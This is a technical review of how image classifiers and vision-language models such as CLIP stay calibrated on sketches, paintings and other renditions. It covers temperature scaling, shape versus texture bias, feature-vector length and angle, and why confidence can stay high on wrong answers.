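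When the researchers degraded the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. So these architectures don't always show falling ECE under shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* attributes the fall to how the ImageNet versions were trained, particularly their long pretraining on similar images. An overseer who fine-tunes one of these networks on a small collection can't assume it will keep the calibration it had on ImageNet.

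### Vision-language models on renditions and sketches

CLIP and similar models use a softmax to turn their scores for the class names into probabilities, so they have a confidence in the same sense as other classifiers. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared 35 of these models with about two dozen ImageNet classifiers on photographs, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They also tested the vision-language models on DomainNet's paintings and sketches.

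Before any correction, the vision-language models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers, some of which had lower ECE. Tu and colleagues then fitted one temperature per model on half of ImageNet's validation photographs. The average ECE of the vision-language models dropped to 0.05, while that of the ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15. These averages are not broken down by test set, but a temperature fitted on ImageNet photographs should not worsen calibration on other ImageNet photographs, so the rise for the ImageNet classifiers probably comes from the art. It may have the same cause as EVA's problem, at least for classifiers that were underconfident on photographs.

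The two groups also differ in architecture, training method and amount of data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of web training. Two of the ImageNet classifiers had first trained on Instagram images, which probably included art.

Tu and colleagues give exact figures for parts of ImageNet-Sketch. They divided it into four groups of classes and calibrated the models without any real test images. GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made one picture per class from them. The researchers fitted a temperature to those pictures.

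| Group of classes | ECE before | ECE after | Gap between average confidence and accuracy, before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 15.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Entity30 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 16.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Living17 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 21.9 points | 11.5 points |
| Nonliving26 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 12.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.07 | 16.5 points | 6.4 points |

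(All figures are averages over models, and the gaps ignore direction.)

The ECE and the gap are almost identical in every row, so each model must have been either overconfident at nearly every confidence level or underconfident at nearly every level. A single temperature can correct this kind of error, which helps explain why such a simple method worked. It worked less well for Living17, a group of animal classes, where average confidence was still off by 11.5 points afterwards.

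Fitting the temperature also took very little data. On ImageNet-Sketch and three other test sets, 40 to 50 labelled images worked nearly as well as the full calibration set, even though they included no example of most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, still lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

Calibration also made the models easier to compare. Differences in average confidence explained only about 60% of the variation in accuracy between models on the two art sets before calibration, but at least 90% after calibration on CIFAR-10 or on DomainNet's "real" images. An overseer could use confidence to choose the best of several vision-language models for unlabelled sketches, though this doesn't prove that one model's confidence will reveal a fall in its own accuracy.

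### Later results for CLIP

On ordinary recognition tasks, CLIP can be well calibrated without any correction. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's average ECE is 4.43% over ten specialised collections, such as pets, cars and food. None of the ten tests art, so this figure does not show how well calibrated CLIP is on drawings.

Calibration errors before temperature scaling are much higher in Tu and colleagues' table. Those errors are for sketches, but the choice of models probably matters too. The 35 models were trained with various methods on between 3 million and 2 billion images. One of them, SigLIP, learned to score each image-text pair separately, so its training never required probabilities that add up to 1 over a list of classes. Knowing only that a model is a vision-language model is not enough to predict its calibration before temperature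 scaling.

Adapting CLIP to a task can undo its good calibration. One common method, prompt tuning, leaves the network unchanged and uses a few labelled examples to learn a replacement for the words around each class name. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) found in *M-PFT* that prompt tuning typically makes CLIP underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones.

Other methods adapt CLIP while it is in use, without labels. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied four of these methods to the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. They looked only at the 61% to 90% of images where adaptation left the answer unchanged. Accuracy on those images could not change, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20 points.

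These figures are for photographs, so the size of the effect on art may differ. But the mechanism does not depend on style, because the methods made the probabilities more concentrated without making the answers more accurate. An overseer who calibrates CLIP and then lets it adapt would need to recheck its calibration.

### Is art a shift for a model trained on the web?

ImageNet's makers excluded drawings and paintings, but web collections include them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how many there are in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train models like CLIP. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They generally counted images with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture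 as renditions.

At least 7.9% of about 200 million distinct images, or roughly 16 million, were renditions. A less strict threshold gave 13.9%. The same classifiers found only 0.4% to 1.2% in ImageNet's training set. ResNets performed about as well on art when the non-natural images were removed from their ImageNet training data, so the few renditions in ImageNet make little difference, and art is a new style for a network trained on it.

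Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small version of CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images to find out how much CLIP's accuracy depends on the art in its training data. They compared it with versions trained on equally large collections that included art. The table shows average accuracy on five photographic test sets and on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's art.

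| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without art in training, accuracy on renditions was about half as high, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The middle row matters because the filter that produced the natural images also removed the ambiguous ones. Adding clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy, so the missing ambiguous images can't be the main cause. The comparison did not control for object classes, which may differ between the natural images and the renditions.

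The test sets also contain images that are not clear renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked 1,000 images from ImageNet-R by hand and classed 22 as natural and 119 as ambiguous. When they kept only clear renditions in the test sets, the natural-only model's accuracy fell further, to 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on a random sample. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. They expect the same for larger training sets, such as the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP, but did not test this.

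Sketches remain harder than photographs even for a model that has trained on art. *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation for Zero-/Few-Shot Training-Free Adaptation of Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model is 66.7% accurate on ImageNet and 46.1% accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes. To stay equally well calibrated on sketches, the model's average confidence would also have to fall by about 20 points. Sketches therefore still test its confidence, though the test is easier than one using a style absent from its training data.

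Vision-language models may therefore be well calibrated on art because they trained on it, and they might be overconfident, as ImageNet networks are, on a style that is rare on the web. Training on web images does not by itself ensure good calibration. Minderer and colleagues found that ResNeXt networks trained on Instagram images were worse calibrated on photographs than conventionally trained ResNets of similar accuracy.

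Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their experiment doesn't show whether art in the training data also improves calibration. Someone could test this directly by fitting a temperature on photographs for their natural-only model and for the one trained with 13 million renditions, then comparing the two models' ECE on sketches. The models are almost equally accurate on photographs, so a large difference on sketches would suggest that the art in the training data caused it.

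## Which features of an image keep confidence high when the answer is wrong?

Existing measurements suggest that a misleading background or texture can keep a classifier's confidence high when its answer is wrong, but they come mostly from altered photographs rather than art. Nobody has yet shown which features have this effect in paintings or sketches. Researchers have studied for years which features decide a classifier's answer, and they still disagree about whether texture or local shape matters more to networks trained on ImageNet, but very few of them recorded confidence.

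### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A sketch keeps an object's outline but not its texture, so a network that recognises cats by their fur should do badly on a drawn cat. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested how much networks depend on texture by making images in which shape and texture belonged to different classes. They chose 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin, all of which their four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm combined the objects with the textures to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

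People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers gave the same images to the networks and mapped each network's answer to one of the 16 categories. The table shows how often answers matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Answers that matched the shape |
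|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

This percentage became known as shape bias. It leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which were common for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported ResNet-50's probabilities for one example. The network gave an ordinary photograph of a cat 71.1% for "tabby cat". It gave the cat with elephant skin 63.9% for "Indian elephant", 26.4% for "indri" (a lemur) and 9.6% for "black swan", which left about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat. The top answer changed from cat to elephant, but confidence fell by only 7 points. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, so it shows only that confidence can stay high in such a case.

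### Training on repainted photographs

The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the class. Shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought accuracy back up to 76.7%.

A network that could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches of an image had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of images when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Small patches therefore contain enough information to classify many photographs, so a network has little need to learn the overall shape.

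For several years, reliance on texture was the standard explanation of why networks fail on sketches. It explains their answers but little about their confidence. The closest evidence on confidence comes from the *PixMix* comparison, where training on repainted photographs lowered a ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-R. But mixing photographs with fractals lowered it further, so the improvement may not come from relying less on texture.

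### Objections to the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour. Second, the texture fills the background as well as the object, so the image contains more texture than shape. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

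The second objection has strong support. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that removing the texture around the object raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%, and that shrinking the image by half as well raised it to 87.7%. The network was the same throughout, so much of its apparent preference for texture came from how the test images were built. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias also rises in every model it covers as the background texture fades.

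Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias ignores answers that match neither an image's shape nor its texture, so a network that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores the same as one that matches them on 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose from all their classes, the answer matched the shape for 4% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture for 21%. About three quarters of the answers matched neither, and an overseer would most like to know how confident the networks were in those.

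### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of using the forced choice. They tested 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories. To weaken shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey.

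| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(Each figure is accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.)

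The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. An older experiment also suggests that networks rely on local shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged silhouettes so that people recognised only 28% of them, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the contour confused the networks but not people.

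Shuffling has side effects, however. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that it creates new edges between the pieces and can mix object with background. It may also simply destroy more information than smoothing does, so they tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each image by a fixed set of wavelet features, which no network had learned, and calculated the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

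$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

At similar SDI, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur, which weakens texture, than from smooth warping, which distorts shape. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but matching the distortions by SDI may not be the only reason, because the new study also replaced shuffling with warping. The result also depends on the wavelet features. If warping disturbs them more than it disturbs the information a network could use, SDI overstates the damage from warping and makes networks look more dependent on texture than they are.

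The dispute is still open, but either account would explain why a network trained on photographs fails on art, because a sketch removes texture and an artist redraws the local contours.

Neither study measured how confident the wrong answers were. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its category received more than half of the total probability, so a right answer could stop counting as correct because confidence fell. They got nearly the same pattern without this rule.

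### Does shape bias predict accuracy on art?

If texture bias causes the failures on art, networks with more shape bias should do better there. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training, averaging their accuracy over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. Among conventionally trained networks, those with more shape bias tended to be moderately more accurate on these sets. Among networks trained on images altered to fool them, accuracy peaked when shape and texture had about equal weight, then fell as shape bias increased further. On ordinary photographs, networks with more shape bias were less accurate.

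They conclude that neither shape bias nor any other bias they tested can by itself explain how well a network generalises. Averaging over the three sets also makes the result for art harder to interpret. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on most of the other test sets, and some of the 48 networks had trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

An earlier paper, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), reports the opposite trend on photographs, where shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy among 16 high-performing models. The models varied in architecture, so the trend may reflect design differences that affect both measures. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem by using only ResNet-50.

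Random variation between training runs is another reason for caution. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each of several methods meant to reduce texture bias. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across runs for ordinary training and for training on Stylized-ImageNet.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylized-ImageNet training |
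|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.8% ± 0.2 | 55.9% ± 0.5 |
| Edges traced by computer | 22.6% ± 3.3 | 58.4% ± 3.1 |
| Sketches | 56.0% ± 1.0 | 70.2% ± 1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 22.8% ± 0.4 | 25.0% ± 0.3 |

(The ImageNet-R figures are lower than the 36% in earlier studies, probably because the networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.)

Ordinary training gave almost the same accuracy on photographs in every run, but accuracy on edges varied more than ten times as much. Accuracy on edges also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers used the edge results to pick the best stopping point for each run, ordinary training averaged 32.6% on edges instead of 22.6%. Researchers who report only one run, or pick the stopping point this way, could easily mistake luck for progress.

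Across all the test sets with a real shift, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. But the statistical test ranks methods over only a handful of test sets, so it can easily miss a real difference, and the 36-point gain on edges is far too large to be chance. That gain hardly carried over to ImageNet-R, where training on Stylized-ImageNet added only about two points. Kalischek and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results can't show how much it varies between runs.

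### Why a painting is not a filtered photograph

The small gain on ImageNet-R makes sense if real art differs from photographs in more than texture. Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* that painters also choose the lighting, contours and setting. A painter may show a giraffe in realistic detail and reduce the background to a few strokes, whereas style transfer treats the whole photograph alike.

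Lin and colleagues tested whether this matters to a network by training a ResNet-18 on photographs alone, on photographs plus restyled copies, and on photographs plus real paintings. They then evaluated each version on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, and on undamaged photographs from a different source. One task used the objects in PACS and the other used materials such as wood and fabric.

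| Training images | Objects, damaged | Objects, other source | Materials, damaged | Materials, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.2% | 82.6% | 54.7% | 41.3% |
| Photographs and restyled copies | 87.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 34.5% |
| Photographs and paintings | 79.7% | 85.4% | 57.9% | 43.9% |

Restyled copies helped most with damaged images but lowered accuracy on photographs from another source. Paintings helped with both kinds of image. Lin and colleagues suggest that restyled copies repeat the original's viewpoint and lighting, so the network learns these too well, while paintings lead it to focus on the object.

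A simpler explanation for part of this is that adding paintings also doubled the number of different scenes. Lin and colleagues checked this for damaged photographs of materials by keeping the total at 30,000 images. An even mix of photographs and paintings gave 56.3% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for photographs alone. The extra scenes could still account for some of the gain on photographs from other sources.

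Style transfer also leaves traces that people can't see. When the researchers filtered invisible fine detail out of the restyled copies, the network's accuracy on noisy photographs of materials fell from 61.9% to 45.8%. Applying the same filter to paintings lowered accuracy by only 5 points. A network's confidence on Stylized-ImageNet might therefore depend partly on traces of the algorithm that paintings don't contain.

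### Deciding the answer and raising confidence

A feature can matter a great deal to confidence without changing the answer. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and each feature $f$ of the image adds an amount $c_f$ to the lead of the "cat" logit over the "dog" logit. The answer is "cat" whenever the total lead is positive, and the probability of "cat" is

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_f c_f}}.$$

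Suppose the shape adds 1 to the lead of "cat" and the fur adds 3. A photograph then has a lead of 4, and the classifier answers "cat" with 98% confidence. A sketch without fur has a lead of 1, and the classifier still answers "cat", but with 73% confidence. If we counted only correct answers, the classifier would seem not to depend on fur, though fur provides most of its confidence. If the sketch also has a paper texture that adds 5 to the lead of "dog", the classifier answers "dog" with 98% confidence, the same confidence it had in the correct answer on the photograph.

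Real networks are not this simple, and what determines the size of their logits is a separate matter. But the example shows why shape bias can't replace a measurement of confidence. As a small illustration, the vision transformer tested by Vishniakov and colleagues had a stronger shape bias than their ConvNeXt, but both were slightly underconfident on ImageNet-R.

### What happens to confidence on altered images

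Few published studies change one feature of an image and report the model's confidence. Backgrounds provide the clearest evidence that a feature can keep confidence high when the answer is wrong. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear on water and land birds on land, so a network can learn to rely on the background.

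The study measures confidence by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. With only two classes, the lowest-entropy answers are exactly those with the highest confidence. In the group of images with the lowest accuracy, the most confident quarter of the answers was right least often. An overseer who referred only the least confident images in that group to a person would have accepted the quarter of answers that was most often wrong. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network showed that confident correct answers depended mostly on the bird, while confident wrong answers depended relatively more on the background.

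Backgrounds can mislead ordinary ImageNet classifiers too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes real photographs of bird feeders without birds that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". The researchers selected photographs with this kind of error, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are.

Many artists simplify the background or leave it out, which could remove a misleading cue or add a new one. Baker and colleagues gave VGG-19, an ImageNet network, 40 outline drawings on a white background. It got none of them right, and "envelope" was its first or second choice for 14. They suggest that the white surface and thin black lines resemble photographs of envelopes, so the blank background may have acted as a cue.

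The same study recorded probabilities for silhouettes filled with another object's texture. VGG-19 gave the class of the shape about 10% on average and the class of the texture about 3%, compared with 90% or more for the correct class of a typical photograph. The network no longer favored the right answer, but its confidence was not necessarily low, because the remaining probability could have been spread across many classes or concentrated on one wrong class. For a glass figurine of a grand piano, the network gave 53% to "radio telescope" and 21% to "grand piano".

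The only direct measurement of confidence on a full set of cue-conflict images comes from models that answer in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed three vision-language models the images with 16 lettered options and calculated the probability of each letter. The models almost always gave each answer a probability near 0 or near 1, whereas a cautious model might divide its probability between "cat" and "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and texture answers were the two most likely letters for only 17.7% of the images.

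So these models showed almost no sign of uncertainty when shape and texture conflicted. Their image-processing part appears to retain both cues, and Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the language part discards one. An ImageNet classifier has no language part, so its confidence could behave differently on the same images.

### An experiment on confidence itself

To find out which features keep confidence high, a researcher would change one feature while holding the object fixed, and record the classifier's confidence as well as its answer. The most useful starting images are artworks the classifier already gets wrong. If blanking out the background lowers confidence in the wrong answer, the background was helping to keep it high. A larger drop from smoothing the brushwork would mean that the brushwork mattered more.

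*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* contains part of such a measurement. Its method destroys the shape of the object, for example by shuffling pieces of the image, and calculates

$$\mathrm{PLPD} = p_{\hat{y}}(x) - p_{\hat{y}}(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $\hat{y}$ the answer to the original. A large value means that the answer depended on shape. But an overseer sees only the confidence of the current answer, $\max_k p_k(x')$. If the probability of "cat" falls from 90% to 5% while "elephant" rises to 90%, PLPD is large but confidence hasn't moved. The experiment would need to record both quantities.

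The experiment would also need three safeguards, which follow from the disputes about accuracy. The alterations should do similar amounts of damage, or the feature changed by the harshest one will look the most important. The classifier should keep the same list of classes throughout, because removing classes from the softmax changes confidence. The researcher should repeat the training several times, as Kalischek and colleagues did.

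Suitable images already exist for surface style. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) used style transfer to render 240 classes of subjects in 20 styles each, while Stylized-ImageNet has only one restyled version of each photograph. A researcher could follow one subject through all 20 styles and see which of them raise or lower confidence. Style transfer is not enough for contour, lighting and background, so artists would have to draw the same object several times, for instance with and without shading, or with a full background and on blank paper.

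## What inside the network sets confidence on an unfamiliar style?

In most classifiers, confidence on an image depends on the length and direction of the final feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer turns into logits. An unfamiliar style can shorten this vector, which lowers confidence, or turn it towards a wrong class, which can leave confidence high. In CLIP, confidence depends only on the vector's direction.

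### Splitting a logit into its parts

Let $h$ be an image's feature vector and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. The logit for that class is

$$z_k = w_k^\top h + b_k = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k + b_k,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length (norm) of a vector, $\theta_k$ the angle between $w_k$ and $h$, and $b_k$ a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever the image shows. The weights and biases are the same for every image, so only the feature length and the angles can make confidence differ between a photograph and a sketch. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that trained networks have small biases and weight vectors of similar length, so the angles mostly decide which class wins.

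If $m$ is the winning class, the softmax formula simplifies to

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}}.$$

As before, only the gaps between logits count. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes and no biases:

| Feature vector | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 6, 2, 1 | cat | 0.98 |
| Same direction, half the length | 3, 1, 0.5 | cat | 0.82 |
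| Turned towards "dog" | 1, 5, 2 | dog | 0.94 |

Halving the vector's length halves every gap, which lowers confidence but can't change the answer, whereas turning the vector changes the answer and barely lowers confidence. An overseer with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would refer the correct answer in the middle row to a person and accept the wrong answer in the row below.

The turned vector need not be shorter than the original. If the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the original vector can have a length of 6.4. The logits 1, 5 and 2 account for a length of only 5.5, and the vector's remaining component can lie in a direction that affects none of the three logits.

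### Preference, not familiarity

Subtracting 10 from each of the photograph's logits gives −4, −8 and −9. Support for every class is now much lower, but confidence is still 0.98 because the gaps between the logits are the same. Confidence measures how much more support one known class has than the others, not how familiar the image is.

Softmax confidence discards the overall level of the logits, which carries useful information. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that the largest raw logit was noticeably better than softmax confidence at detecting images of unknown classes, and that feature length alone also worked well. The test did not cover new styles.

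Confidence also misses some changes in the features. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that confidence hardly changes when the features shift slightly at right angles to the direction in which it rises fastest. They combined confidence with a measure of how far an image's features lie from those of known examples. Across five networks, the combination matched or beat confidence alone at finding mistakes in 382 of 385 comparisons, with the largest gains on natural shifts such as ImageNet-R. An artwork's features therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the confidence score.

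*COSTARR* (2025) discusses the "familiarity hypothesis", which holds that scores based on logits or softmax fall when familiar features are missing but don't reliably fall when unexpected ones appear. If this is right, a pencil drawing that leaves out a cat's fur should lower confidence more reliably than a painting that keeps the fur and adds heavy brushwork.

### How much length and angle matter

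Pearce and colleagues combine length and angle in a simplified formula for $K$ classes. It assumes that the class weights point in evenly spread directions and that the features are equally unlike all the losing classes:

$$\hat{p} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-\|h\|\left(\cos\theta_m + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]}.$$

With 1,000 classes, shortening the feature vector by a quarter lowers confidence from 90% to 48%. Reducing the winning class's cosine by a quarter has almost the same effect. Real ImageNet networks fit the formula less well, because related classes such as dog breeds have similar weight vectors.

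Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, removed feature length from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed at 95.4%, but ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.893 because the probabilities became nearly even. The exact size of that rise is doubtful, since the reported entropy is higher than is possible with ten classes. The main result still follows from the formula, which shows that without biases, removing the length changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

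Tian and colleagues also found that feature length may not change when images get harder. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, longer features still reduce the training loss, so training lengthens them for nearly every image. When they added noise to CIFAR-100 photographs, the features stayed almost as long as before, though their angles changed. They attribute overconfidence under shift to this insensitivity. Feature length does respond to some unfamiliar images, however. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 90%.

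### A proof that confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many networks make predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs far from their training data. The theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and similar operations. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

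Now multiply all the pixel values of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one and never leaves. From then on, the gap between the winning class and any other class $j$ is

$$z_m - z_j = \alpha\,(v_m - v_j)^\top x + (a_m - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slope and constant for class $k$ in that region. The gap grows without limit, so confidence approaches 1. This happens for almost every starting direction, unless two classes have identical slopes. Temperature scaling only delays it, because the gap eventually outgrows any fixed divisor.

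Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values above the maximum and were no longer valid images, so they say the theorem does not directly apply to images. But when they forced the values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the inputs.

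Their results on real pictures are less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which is still far too high because none of those pictures belonged to its ten classes.

### Evidence that outputs drift towards a constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network's outputs often move towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the image. For an ordinary classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in the training data, so with 200 equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.5%.

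They tested this on art as well as on other shifts. One ResNet-50 trained on photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, and they tested it on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Another trained on product images from OfficeHome, a collection of household objects in four styles, and they tested it on the photographs, clipart and art. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new images from the training images. They then measured the average distance between the network's probabilities and the constant guess, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For $K$ equally common classes, this distance is

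$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \ln K - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, so a smaller distance usually means lower confidence. The less familiar the images were, the smaller the distance tended to be.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to shrinking features. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and features from training images lie mostly along those directions. Features from unfamiliar images are less aligned with them, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases dominate. In the small networks they examined, the biases alone produced nearly the constant guess. A ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch showed the same general pattern. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) shows that in the extreme case, where the features shrink to zero and the last layer has no biases, every class gets exactly the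 same probability.

The drift has known exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier had longer feature vectors than normal and moved its outputs away from the constant. Noise had a similar effect on a network that estimated age from faces, possibly because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models give some clearly unfamiliar inputs very high confidence. Average confidence can therefore fall while many wrong answers stay above an overseer's threshold.

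The constant guess is useful to an overseer only if it leads to caution. Kang and colleagues trained another set of networks to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that falls back on predicting average rewards will abstain. On OfficeHome and three other collections, these networks abstained more often as images became less familiar, and received more reward than ordinary classifiers. But the ordinary classifiers were easy to beat because they had no confidence threshold and always answered.

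### When does each result apply to a drawing?

Hein and colleagues mean something different by unfamiliar inputs than Kang and colleagues do. Pearce and colleagues explain that magnifying an input also magnifies its features, while an unfamiliar picture with ordinary pixel values often produces shorter features or unusual combinations of them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also treats each result as correct under its own conditions.

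A drawing has pixel values in the same range as a photograph, so the limit in Hein and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to it. A software fault that passed values from 0 to 255 to a network designed for 0 to 1 would come closer to that limit. Newer architectures may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network for each image. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer-normalisation step keeps outputs bounded for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. But a bounded output can still be very confident. With 1,000 classes, a logit 12 higher than every other gives 99.4% confidence.

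A drawing is more likely to follow Kang and colleagues' pattern when it contains few of the features the network learned, such as a faint outline without fur or shading. If the drawing's marks resemble features of another class, the feature vector can turn towards that class and stay long. This may have happened with the outline drawings that VGG-19 classified as envelopes, but nobody measured their feature vectors. A single style could produce both effects, lowering average confidence while still causing some confident mistakes.

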